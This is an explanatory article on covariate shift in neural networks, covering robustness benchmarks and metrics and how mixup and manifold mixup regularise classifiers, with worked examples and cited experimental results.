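# Mixup and manifold mixup as defences against covariate shift in neural networks

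## What is covariate shift, and how is robustness to it measured?

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of a model's inputs between training and use, while the correct label for any given input stays the same. It often makes neural networks less accurate, and they can still assign high probability to their wrong answers. Researchers have proposed mixup and manifold mixup as defences that add little computation to training. Mixup trains a network on weighted averages of pairs of examples, while manifold mixup averages the network's hidden representations instead.

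For example, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, trained a network to detect breast cancer in small image patches of lymph node tissue from several hospitals. It was right on 93.2% of new patches from those hospitals, but on only 70.3% of patches from a hospital outside the training set. Laboratories stain tissue before photographing it under a microscope, and the result looks different from one hospital to the next. Earlier work on similar slides suggests that staining is the main difference between hospitals.

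Write x for the input (the patch) and y for the label (tumour or no tumour). Covariate shift then means

P_train(x) ≠ P_test(x), but P_train(y | x) = P_test(y | x).

In this example of covariate shift, the colours change but the correct diagnosis for a given patch stays the same. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) credits the definition of covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

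### Other kinds of shift

In label shift, the class proportions P(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(x | y), does not. For example, a hospital that treats sicker patients would produce a higher proportion of tumour patches, but those patches would look the same as before.

Subpopulation shift is a change in the proportions of groups that were all present in training. For example, an online comment filter may be trained on few comments about a religious group and later receive many. This is covariate shift if the input reveals the group, as the text of such a comment does. Koh and colleagues contrast subpopulation shift with domain generalisation, where the test data come from domains (hospitals, cameras, countries) that were absent from training.

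Covariate shift differs from concept shift, in which P(y | x) changes. If pathologists at the new hospital distinguish tumour from healthy tissue differently, even a network that has perfectly learned the old hospital's labels will make mistakes there. Covariate shift also differs from the problem of semantic outliers, which are inputs that belong to none of the classifier's classes. A photograph of a shoe, for example, is neither tumour nor healthy tissue.

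Real shifts tend to combine covariate shift with other changes in the data. Moving a wildlife classifier to a new camera changes the lighting and background, which is covariate shift, but also how often each species appears, which is label shift.

The definition also has a technical problem. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that P_train(y | x) has no determinate value outside the support of the training distribution, which is roughly the region where it puts any probability. If no training hospital ever produces slides of a certain colour, the training distribution fixes no label for them, so the left-hand side of the equality in the definition has no determinate value. To address this, they pair test inputs with nearby training inputs, using entropic optimal transport, and compare the labels across each pair. Work on image classifiers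 mostly relies on the less formal assumption that a person would give the shifted image the same label.

### Ordinary training and its blind spot

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. Given n training examples, it looks for the network f with the lowest average loss,

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ measures how far the network's output is from the label. The sum involves f only at the training inputs. Two networks that agree on all of those inputs have exactly the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. For new inputs from the training distribution this usually does little harm, because there are training examples close by. Far from the data, the architecture, the random starting weights and the optimiser settle what the network does.

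*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It reports an experiment in which networks were trained with different random seeds to tell cats from dogs. On average, 78% of the networks agreed on the label of a test image of a cat or dog, and a modestly lower 71% agreed on images from eight classes they had never seen. On random noise they agreed almost perfectly, nearly always predicting "cat". A lack of constraint therefore may not show up as disagreement, because networks that share an architecture and an optimiser can all reach the same arbitrary answer.

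The classical remedy for covariate shift is to reweight the training examples. Each example gets the weight w(x) = P_test(x) / P_train(x), so inputs that are more common at test time than in training count for more. If the training support covers the test support, the weighted training loss equals the test loss in expectation. If it does not, Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems* that the weighted objective is lower than the test loss for every classifier, because it omits the part of the test distribution outside the training support, where there are no examples to weight.

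Reweighting has a further problem in deep networks, even within the support of the training distribution. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) explains that reweighting helps a model that is too simple to fit all the data, because the weights determine where it makes its errors. A large network can fit every training example, so it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton found that the effect of the weights faded as training went on, though some kinds of regularisation restored part of it. They weighted classes rather than inputs, so their evidence applies to covariate shift only by analogy.

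### Two tasks

A network that is robust to unfamiliar inputs classifies shifted inputs correctly and gives low confidence to inputs it cannot classify, either because they are semantic outliers or because the shift is too severe. Success at one of these tasks does not imply success at the other. For example, a network could recognise every unusually stained tumour and still classify an image of a shoe as a tumour with 99% confidence.

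*Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) introduced two test sets based on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs of objects from ImageNet classes, which a good classifier should identify correctly. ImageNet-O contains 2,000 images of things outside those classes, for which a good classifier should have low confidence in its predictions. ImageNet has a class for triceratops, for instance, but not for Tyrannosaurus. DenseNet-121, a common network, classified about 2% of ImageNet-A correctly and did little better than chance at distinguishing ImageNet-O from ordinary images.

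### The test sets

The corruption benchmarks come closest to the strict definition. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used software to add 15 kinds of damage to clean test images, each at five severities. The damage falls into four families, which are noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. This produced ImageNet-C from ImageNet and CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. CIFAR-100-C applies the same method to 100 classes. The benchmarks also include four spare corruptions, and later papers differ in how many kinds they count. *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift* (2021), for example, lists 16.

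Every corrupted image keeps the label of its original, which is reasonable while a person can still see the object but less so when heavy fog hides it. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) notes that robustness to one corruption can correlate with robustness to another, so an average over the 15 corruptions may count the same ability more than once.

CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2 are attempts to recreate the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, used the same image sources and cleaning steps to collect 2,000 images for CIFAR-10.1 and 10,000 for ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet-V2, but the ranking of the models barely changed. An earlier report, *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018),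 had described the CIFAR-10.1 images as unseen data from the same distribution. Recht and colleagues later concluded that the distribution had shifted towards slightly harder images.

The size of that change is uncertain for ImageNet-V2. The set has three versions, each built by sampling the candidate images differently, and models nearly match their original accuracy on the version with only the easiest candidates. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, cite another group's estimate that the accuracy drop shrinks to 3.6% after a correction for biases in how the images were selected.

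CIFAR-10.2 is another replication of CIFAR-10, but it fits the definition of covariate shift only loosely. *Deephys* (2023), a study of what individual neurons respond to, reports that accuracy on it is about 10% lower than on CIFAR-10 and that it contains many mislabelled and difficult images. Wrong labels change P(y | x), so robustness to covariate shift cannot correct for them.

Two sets replace photographs with artwork. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions (paintings, toys, embroidery, tattoos) of 200 ImageNet classes. A ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassified 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50,000 black-and-white images, 50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The team found them by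 searching the web for "sketch of" each class name, and added flipped and rotated copies to classes that had too few. Chen and Xia's difficulty applies to both sets. ImageNet's annotators were told to reject drawings, so the training data contain almost no evidence about how to label a drawing, and the sets use the labels people find natural.

ImageNet-A is also a loose example of covariate shift, because its images were selected using one architecture's mistakes. Its creators kept only images that ResNet-50 classifiers got wrong, then checked the labels by hand. They estimate that people can still classify about 90% of the images correctly. A better score may partly mean that a network makes different mistakes from ResNet-50.

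WILDS, the source of the tumour example, gathers ten datasets in which the shift arose in practice: new hospitals, new wildlife cameras, new laboratory batches, later years, other countries. Several fit the definition of covariate shift only loosely. The species mix varies from camera to camera, and in the product review dataset two customers may give different star ratings to the same words. Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which ordinary training loses a lot of accuracy and left out others on which it did not, so WILDS doesn't show how often real shifts reduce accuracy. The three methods they tried for shifted data generally failed to beat ERM, except on the comment filter, a case of subpopulation shift.

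### The measures

Accuracy under shift is the share of shifted test inputs that the network classifies correctly. The drop from in-distribution accuracy is harder to interpret, because the shifted data may be more difficult. Koh and colleagues therefore prefer to compare against a network trained partly on the test distribution when they have enough data. They could not do this for every dataset, and the 93.2% and 70.3% in the tumour example were measured on patches from different hospitals, so part of that gap may reflect harder patches. Accuracy on the unseen hospital also had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across repeat runs, so a gain of two or three points there is weak evidence of improvement without many runs.

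Studies of ImageNet-C often report mean corruption error (mCE) instead. For each of the 15 corruptions, researchers add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The mCE is the average of these ratios, as a percentage. Lower is better, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of the test data where it performs worst. On the comment dataset in WILDS, an ERM network classified 92.2% of comments correctly overall but 56.0% in the worst group.

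AUROC and TNR95 measure outlier detection, which usually treats low confidence as the sign of an outlier. AUROC is the probability that the detector scores a random outlier as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, and 50% is chance. TNR95 is the share of outliers rejected when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. Suppose a network classifies 20 in-distribution inputs, with confidence 0.99 on ten, 0.80 on nine and 0.60 on one, and four outliers, with confidences 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.50.

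- For AUROC, compare every outlier with every in-distribution input, which makes 80 pairs. The outliers have the lower confidence in 10, 10, 19 and 20 pairs respectively. That is 59 of 80, or about 74%.
- For TNR95, the threshold must keep 19 of the 20 in-distribution inputs, so it can be no higher than 0.80. Two of the four outliers fall below it, which gives 50%.

TNR95 and AUROC differ because TNR95 depends on the ordinary inputs on which the network is least confident. A training method that lowers the network's confidence on a few ordinary inputs can greatly reduce TNR95 while barely changing AUROC.

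Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. Predictions are sorted into bins by confidence, and each bin's gap is weighted by the number of predictions in it. Suppose a network classifies 100 shifted images. On 60 of them its confidence is 0.90 and it gets 45 right (75%), a gap of 15 points. On the other 40 its confidence is 0.60 and it gets 26 right (65%), a gap of 5 points. The ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points. ECE counts both the overconfidence in the first bin and the underconfidence in the second as error.

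A network can have a low ECE and still be poor at detecting outliers. The network in this example is right on 71 of the 100 images. If it reported a confidence of 0.71 for every input, including outliers, its ECE on these images would be zero and its AUROC would be 50%.

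## How does mixing inputs and labels change what a network learns?

Ordinary training constrains a network only at the training inputs. Input mixup also constrains it along the straight lines between them. As an input moves along the line from one example to another, the network should shift its prediction from the first label to the second at a steady rate. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues proposed the method in *mixup* (2017) as a replacement for empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It takes a few lines of code and adds little computation.

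### The algorithm

Mixup uses one-hot labels: lists with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. Training repeats four steps:

1. Pick two training examples at random, (xᵢ, yᵢ) and (xⱼ, yⱼ).
2. Draw a mixing weight λ between 0 and 1 from a Beta(α, α) distribution. The mixing strength α is a setting that stays fixed throughout training.
3. Average the inputs and the labels with the same weight: x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ and ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.
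4. Adjust the network to lower its loss on (x̃, ỹ).

In practice, the code draws one λ for a whole batch of images and mixes the batch with a shuffled copy of itself.

A three-pixel picture of a cat might have brightness values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4, and one of a dog 0.1, 0.6 and 0.8. Mixing them with λ = 0.7 gives a picture with pixels 0.66, 0.32 and 0.52, and a label of 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is then −0.7 log p(cat) − 0.3 log p(dog), where p is the probability that the network gives to each class. A network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and "dog" 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. At 0.9 and 0.1 the loss is 0.76, and at 0.7 and 0.3 it reaches its minimum of 0.61.

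Under empirical risk minimisation (ERM), a network can keep lowering its loss towards zero by becoming more confident, but under mixup the average loss cannot reach zero. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that it cannot fall below 0.45 with ten equally common classes and α = 1.

The mixing strength α determines how evenly two images are mixed. With α = 1, every λ is equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two thirds of the draws fall below 0.1 or above 0.9, so most mixed images look like one of the originals with a faint trace of the other. With α = 32, λ has a standard deviation of only 0.06 around 0.5, and nearly every image is close to an even blend. *Mixup Regularization* (El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) describes the two limits. As α approaches 0, λ becomes either 0 or 1, which reduces mixup to ERM. As α grows without bound,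 λ approaches 1/2.

Using mixup with α = 1, Zhang, Cisse and colleagues reduced an 18-layer ResNet's error on ordinary test images from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, values of α between 0.1 and 0.4 helped, while large values caused underfitting, meaning the network no longer fitted even the training data well. The gain on ImageNet was also larger with longer training. Mixup reduced ResNet-50's error by 0.2 percentage points after 90 epochs (passes through the training data) and by 1.5 points after 200.

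### Neighbourhoods in place of points

Mixup belongs to a family of methods called vicinal risk minimisation (VRM). ERM treats the n training examples as if they were the whole data distribution. VRM replaces each example with a neighbourhood, a distribution ν(x̃, ỹ | xᵢ, yᵢ) over nearby inputs and their labels. It draws m new examples from these neighbourhoods and minimises their average loss,

(1/m) Σ ℓ(f(x̃ₖ), ỹₖ).

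The simplest neighbourhood consists of copies of xᵢ with a little random noise added and the label unchanged. Standard image augmentation is also a form of VRM, in which the neighbourhood of a photograph contains its mirror image and slightly rotated or rescaled copies. But someone has to know which changes preserve the label, and these differ from one kind of data to another. These neighbourhoods also contain no information about the transition between classes, because every neighbour has the same label as the original.

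In mixup, the neighbourhood of an example consists of the line segments from it to all the other training examples, and the label changes along each segment. This requires no knowledge of images, so the same code also runs on sound recordings and tables of numbers. However, the mixed labels are a convention, and nobody has judged that 0.7 is the right probability of "cat" for a blend of 70% cat and 30% dog.

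### The argument from linearity

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argue that a network's predictions oscillate less outside the training examples if the network behaves linearly between them. They add that linear behaviour is a sensible default where there are no data because it is among the simplest behaviours a network could have.

*mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization* compares two networks with the same architecture, one trained on CIFAR-10 with empirical risk minimization (ERM) and the other with mixup. Both were evaluated at points between random pairs of training images, and a prediction counted as a "miss" if it matched neither image's class. The mixup network had fewer misses. It also had smaller gradients with respect to the input, so its output changed more slowly as the input changed. But mixup trains on this kind of input, so the results confirm that the network learned its training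 task and are only weak evidence about other unfamiliar inputs.

An experiment with wrong labels is better evidence that mixup changes what a network learns. The same team replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. The ERM network memorised them, with a training error of 0.28% on the corrupted examples, and its final test error was 16.6%. With α = 8, the mixup network had a training error of 86% on the corrupted examples, and its test error was 6.4%. Fitting a single wrong label requires a sharp spike in the network's output around one input. Mixup penalises such a spike because its loss also covers the lines from that input to every other example.

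### Mixup as a penalty on slopes

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, put the idea of smoothness into mathematics. Consider a classifier with two classes, where f(x) is the network's score for the positive class and pᵢ is the probability it gives to that class at xᵢ. Every mixed input is a training input that has moved some way towards another one, so a Taylor expansion around the training inputs gives

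mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃.

The easiest term to interpret is

R₂ = (E[(1 − λ)²] / 2n) Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · averageⱼ [∇f(xᵢ) · (xⱼ − xᵢ)]².

It penalises the squared slope of the score in the directions of the other training examples. The factor pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) makes the penalty largest where the network is unsure. R₃ involves second derivatives, which measure curvature, and it vanishes for networks built from the common ReLU units because such networks are linear in pieces. The remaining term is

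R₁ = (E[1 − λ] / n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ) · (x̄ − xᵢ),

where x̄ is the average training input. An example adds to the penalty if the score for its correct class falls as the input moves towards that average. If the score rises instead, the contribution is negative, and mixup rewards a steeper slope. Zou, Verma and colleagues (2022), in *MixupE*, found such negative contributions early in training in two ResNets on CIFAR-10. Mixup therefore doesn't always flatten a network. Their variant, MixupE, adds a penalty on the absolute value of an approximation to this term, and it raised ImageNet accuracy by 0.8 points over ordinary mixup.

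The expansion is most accurate for small steps, but mixup's steps are often large. In these formulas λ follows a Beta(α + 1, α) distribution, so the average step, E[1 − λ], is α/(2α + 1) of the way to another example. That is a seventh for α = 0.2 and a third for α = 1. Zou and colleagues show that the full expansion contains derivatives of every order. Zhang, Deng and colleagues did find that the approximate loss closely tracked the real one, but they tested only a logistic regression and a two-layer network on a toy dataset.

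The expansion also leads to a result about robustness to adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input designed to cause an error. For networks that fit their training data, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under attacks up to a certain size, so lowering the first also limits the second. That size depends on the smallest cosine, across all training examples, between an input and the network's gradient at that input. In a toy network, this cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.06 during training. With α = 1, the larger value corresponds to attacks of about 2% of the length of the shortest training input. The theorem therefore covers small changes to training inputs, but not the much larger changes that heavy fog or a different tissue stain makes to an image.

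*On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) shows that the mixup loss is exactly the ERM loss on altered data with random noise. The alteration pulls every input and label towards the training set average, by a quarter of the way when α = 1. In a problem with ten equally common classes, the correct class then has a label of 0.775 instead of 1, and each of the others has 0.025. This resembles label smoothing, an older technique that discourages extreme confidence. The input noise is correlated with the label noise, and together they produce a penalty on how steeply the network's output changes with its input.

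Mixup pulls training inputs toward their average, so they no longer match real test images, which are not pulled this way. Carratino and colleagues therefore recommend applying the same shrinkage to inputs at test time, which takes one line of code. In their experiments, this improved accuracy and calibration, which is how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy.

### Beyond the training data

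All mixed inputs lie inside the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training examples. Suppose the average redness of the training slides from several hospitals ranges from 0.4 to 0.6. A mixed slide can have any redness in that range, including values that no hospital produced, so mixup may well help with a new hospital whose slides fall in a gap between the others. But no mixture can have a redness of 0.8. Two networks that agree everywhere inside the hull have the same mixup loss, however much they differ outside it. The ERM loss doesn't depend on a network's outputs outside the hull either, or on its outputs in the gaps between training examples. The claim that linearity reduces oscillations "outside" the training examples is therefore much better supported in the gaps than beyond the hull.

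Mixup can still indirectly affect predictions outside the hull, because the network uses the same weights for every input. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) analyse models simple enough to work out this effect by hand.

A linear model is already linear between examples, and mixup provably has no effect on the solution of linear regression with squared error and an intercept. If λ is the mixing weight and c is the average of λ(1 − λ), the mixup loss equals (1 − 2c) times the ordinary loss plus 2c times the square of the average error. The best ordinary fit already has an average error of zero, so it minimises both parts.

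Their logistic example has a different outcome. It uses eight training points. One of the four at x = −1 is positive, as are three of the four at x = 1. The model gives a positive label the probability σ(b + wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). ERM matches the observed frequencies of 1/4 and 3/4 exactly, with b = 0 and w = log 3 ≈ 1.099.

With mixup at α = 1, half of the random pairs combine two examples with the same x. Their average labels are still 1/4 and 3/4, so these pairs alone would leave the slope at log 3. The other half combine an example at −1 with one at 1. The mixed input u is then equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and its average label lies on the straight line 1/2 + u/4. The ERM model's logistic curve does not follow this line. At u = 0.5, the model predicts 0.634, while the average mixed label is 0.625. The curve is too high everywhere between 0 and 1 and too low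 everywhere between −1 and 0, so a flatter slope reduces the mixup loss.

Hanselle and colleagues establish the direction of the change but not its size. Solving numerically for the minimum gives b = 0 and a slope of about 1.087. For a test input at x = 3, well outside the training data, the two models predict:

| | Slope | Probability of a positive label at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.099 | 0.964 |
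| Mixup (α = 1) | 1.087 | 0.963 |

The flatter slope lowers the model's confidence outside the training data, as the argument from linearity suggests, but only by about a tenth of a percentage point. Both models predict the same class for every input, because both switch from negative to positive at x = 0, and both approach certainty as x grows. If the true frequency at x = 3 were still 3/4, each would be overconfident by about 21 points. Stronger mixing would not fix this, because as α grows, the pairs that combine −1 with 1 fall near u = 0, where the slope has almost no influence on the prediction, and the mixup slope returns to log 3.

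A deep network is far more flexible than a two-parameter model, so the size of the effect in this example doesn't carry over to deep networks. But the example shows that mixup doesn't always make a classifier appropriately uncertain far from its training data.

### When mixed labels conflict with real ones

Mixup can also cause problems inside the convex hull of the training data. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, describe manifold intrusion, in which a mixed example lands on or near a real example with a conflicting label. An even blend of a handwritten "1" and a handwritten "5" can look like an "8", but mixup labels it half "1" and half "5". A network cannot fit both that label and the real eights, so it underfits.

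The paper that introduced AdaMixUp compared mixup at its default strength with ordinary training on eight datasets. Mixup reduced error on four, including CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and increased it on the other four. Error rose from 0.52% to 0.57% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and from 53.0% to 54.9% on ImageNet with small image crops. With only a fifth of the training images, it rose from 7.7% to 7.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 28.5% to 29.4% on CIFAR-100. AdaMixUp learns how far it can mix each pair without intrusion, which occurs when a mixed example's label conflicts with that of a real example. It had lower error than ordinary training on all eight datasets.

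Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-Style Training*, construct a training set of three points that a network trained with mixup can fail to learn. The points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, with classes A, B and A. When α is large, nearly all mixes are even, and an even mix of 0 and 2 lands on 1 with the label A. Of the nine equally likely ordered pairs, two produce this mix and only one pairs the point at 1 with itself, so the best prediction near 1 is A with probability 2/3. A small network approached this value as α increased, giving class A a probability at the middle point of 0.16 with α = 1, 0.60 with α = 32 and 0.65 with α = 128. It therefore misclassified that point at the two larger values of α.

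The paper also proves that this cannot happen if no training example lies on a line segment between another example and an example of a different class. Under that condition, a sufficiently flexible classifier that minimises the mixup loss also classifies every training example correctly. Such exact alignments are rare among images. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, networks trained on almost perfectly even mixes (α = 1024) came within one percentage point of ERM's accuracy on the original training images. Mixed images were also far in pixel distance from training images of any third class.

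Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that intrusion does not explain why large values of α reduce accuracy on these benchmarks, contrary to what Guo and colleagues had suggested. The question remains open because high training accuracy shows only that the network can fit the real examples despite the mixed ones. The conflict between the two could still distort its predictions on new images. When Guo and colleagues removed the component of AdaMixUp that detects intrusion, error on CIFAR-100 rose from 21.0% to 24.8%, which suggests that intrusion matters. But that component also influences how strongly the method mixes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of intrusion.

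Whether mixup changes the classifier depends on the data and the model. For linear classifiers on random Gaussian data with many more dimensions than examples, Chidambaram and colleagues prove that mixup and ERM almost always learn the same decision boundary. But on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, an ERM network separated the classes almost entirely by horizontal position, while mixup networks followed the crescents' curves. A classifier that relies on one feature is vulnerable to any shift in that feature, so mixup could plausibly help under covariate shift by reducing that reliance, though a result on two crescents may not carry over to photographs.

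### Training for too long

If the true probability of a class does not change linearly between two examples, the mixed label is wrong at some of the points between them. Liu and colleagues treat this error as label noise and argue that it does harm late in training, because networks tend to learn the clean pattern in noisy data first and fit the noise afterwards. For a simplified regression model, they derive an upper bound on the test error. One part of the bound shrinks during training as the model learns the pattern, and another grows as it fits the noise. Together they can produce a U-shaped curve.

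Training with mixup for too long can reduce a network's test accuracy. An 18-layer ResNet trained with mixup on CIFAR-10, without other augmentation, started to lose test accuracy after about 200 epochs, while a network trained without mixup, by standard empirical risk minimisation (ERM), continued to improve. The mixup network still performed better for the first 400 epochs. The decline started sooner with less training data. Random crops and flips delayed it considerably, which makes it less of a concern for ordinary training schedules. Switching from mixup to ERM partway through training prevented the decline if the switch came neither too early nor too late.

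Liu and colleagues also tested the over-trained networks on shifted images. On CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, two replications of the CIFAR-10 test set, accuracy fell with longer training, as it did on the original test set. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe level of Gaussian noise, accuracy kept rising. The best time to stop mixup training therefore depends on the shift, and a stopping time chosen on clean validation images may be wrong for shifted ones.

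## What does manifold mixup add by mixing hidden representations?

Manifold mixup averages hidden representations, the lists of numbers that a network's inner layers compute from an input. Verma, Lamb and colleagues proposed it in *Manifold Mixup* (2018) as an extension of input mixup. An even blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure and rarely resembles a real scene. Later layers of a trained network respond more to shapes and parts of objects than to single pixels, so averaging their outputs might represent something that could exist.

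### The algorithm

Write the network as f(x) = f_k(g_k(x)), where g_k is the part from the input up to layer k and f_k is the rest. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Pick a layer k at random from a set S of eligible layers.
2. Run two batches of examples, x and x′, through the network as far as layer k. This gives the representations g_k(x) and g_k(x′).
3. Draw a mixing weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution and use it to average both the representations and the one-hot labels: h̃ = λg_k(x) + (1 − λ)g_k(x′) and ỹ = λy + (1 − λ)y′.
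4. Run h̃ through the remaining layers to get the prediction f_k(h̃).
5. Compute the loss between f_k(h̃) and ỹ, and update all layers, including those before layer k.

Training therefore minimises

E[ℓ(f_k(λg_k(x) + (1 − λ)g_k(x′)), λy + (1 − λ)y′)],

where the average runs over pairs of examples, mixing weights and eligible layers. The input counts as layer 0, so the method reduces to input mixup if S contains only that layer. In practice the second batch is again a shuffled copy of the first, and all pairs share one layer.

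On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images, an 18-layer ResNet had an error of 4.83% without mixup, 3.82% with input mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup. On CIFAR-100, the errors were 24.0%, 22.1% and 20.3%. The manifold mixup networks used α = 2 and the input mixup networks used α = 1, but this doesn't explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where input mixup did no better with α = 2. Strong mixing lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Manifold mixup had an accuracy of 48.1% with α = 2 and 58.7% with α = 0.2, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training.

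### What an average can mean

If one picture shows a digit tilted 60° to the left and another shows the same digit tilted 60° to the right, averaging their pixels gives two faint digits that cross each other, whereas averaging their angles gives a single upright digit.

Verma and colleagues measured how much this difference can matter, using computer-generated digits with known angles. In all three tasks, the training digits had angles between −70° and −50° or between 50° and 80°. In tasks A and B, digits in the first range were class 0 and those in the second were class 1. In task C, the classes were the digits 1 and 7. The test digits had angles between the two ranges, so each task is a small case of covariate shift. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

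| Task | Test angles | No mixup | Input mixup | Mixing the true factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −30° to −10° (class 0), 10° to 30° (class 1) | 1.6 | 0.0 | 94.77 |
| B | −30° to −20° (class 0), −10° to 30° (class 1) | 21.25 | 18.40 | 84.02 |
| C | −30° to 30° (both digits) | 63.05 | 66.09 | 99.06 |

Mixing pixels barely changed accuracy but lowered the average loss in every task. In tasks A and B, where accuracy fell slightly, the lower loss means the network's mistakes were less confident.

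Task B also shows a limit of mixing in the ideal space. The middles of the two training ranges are −60° and 65°, so an even mix of a typical pair has an angle of 2.5°, and a network trained on such mixes should switch classes near that angle. It would then misclassify the test digits between −10° and 2.5°, which are just under a third of class 1. If the two classes are equally common, accuracy would be about 84%, almost exactly what Verma and colleagues measured. The training data for tasks A and B are identical and do not determine where the switch should be. Mixing puts it halfway, which suits task A better.

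The experimenters supplied the angles in these tasks, so no network had to discover them. The results show how much averaging would help in an ideal representation, but they are not evidence that networks learn one. Verma and colleagues say the comparison is not a fair test of manifold mixup.

There is some reason to expect averages of hidden representations to be meaningful. The last layer of a classifier is linear, so the earlier layers must arrange the classes so that flat boundaries can separate them. Verma and colleagues also point to word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. In some of these, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lies close to "queen".

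But averages of learned representations can also be misleading. *inversedMixup* (2026) describes a method for turning mixed text embeddings back into readable sentences. In a manual inspection, the meaning of these sentences often did not match the mixed label, whatever the mixing weight. Some belonged wholly to one of the two original classes and others to neither, which is manifold intrusion in a learned space. El-Laham and colleagues found that manifold mixup did poorly on a toy problem with three classes arranged in concentric rings, where the average of two points from the outer ring can land on an inner one. A small network that mixed at its first hidden layer had about twice the loss of an ERM network, even on test data from the training distribution.

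### Why the classes become flatter

Manifold mixup also lets the network move the points it mixes. Suppose two lines, each joining a cat to a dog, cross at a point that is halfway along the first but 95% of the way to the dog along the second. The label there is half cat and half dog on the first line but 95% dog on the second. The network can make only one prediction at that point, so it cannot fit both labels. Under input mixup the conflict is permanent because the images stay where they are, but under manifold mixup the earlier layers can rearrange the representations until the labels agree. One way is to remove the variation within each class that points towards other classes, which Verma and colleagues call flattening.

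The theorem in the manifold mixup paper describes an ideal case of mixing hidden representations. Let D be the number of dimensions in the hidden layer and d the number of classes. If D ≥ d − 1, the loss can reach zero with a linear output map, f(h) = Aᵀh + b. Such a map turns the average of two representations into the average of their outputs, so it fits every mixed label as long as it maps each unmixed training example exactly to its one-hot label. The d one-hot labels are the corners of a figure with d − 1 dimensions (a triangle for three classes), so d − 1 hidden dimensions are enough. If D is larger, the remaining D − d + 1 directions don't affect the output, and examples of the same class can differ only in those directions.

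With three classes and two hidden dimensions, all cats could be at (0, 0), all dogs at (1, 0) and all horses at (0, 1). The output map is then

p(cat) = 1 − h₁ − h₂, p(dog) = h₁, p(horse) = h₂.

A mix of 70% cat and 30% dog lies at (0.3, 0), and the map gives it probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, which match its label. A dog at (0.8, 0.1) would get probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which don't match its label of 100% dog. Every dog must therefore be at exactly (1, 0), and each of the other classes must likewise collapse to a point. With a third hidden dimension that the map ignores, each class could spread out along a line.

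The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The layers before and after the mixing point must be able to compute any function, and training must find the best solution. The loss must also be zero when the prediction equals the label, which holds for squared error but not for cross-entropy on mixed labels. Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024), in *Pushing Boundaries*, found that the choice of loss also changes the geometry of the last hidden layer in networks trained with input mixup. With squared error, the features of mixed images were simple averages of class features, as in the linear picture. With cross-entropy, mixes of different classes formed channels along the decision boundary.

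The theorem's proof also constructs only one solution with zero loss and doesn't rule out others. In three or more dimensions, lines between points in general position almost never cross, so a flexible enough output map could fit every mixed label without flattening the classes. A real network is more likely to flatten them, because its output changes fairly smoothly and can't easily fit very different labels on lines that nearly touch.

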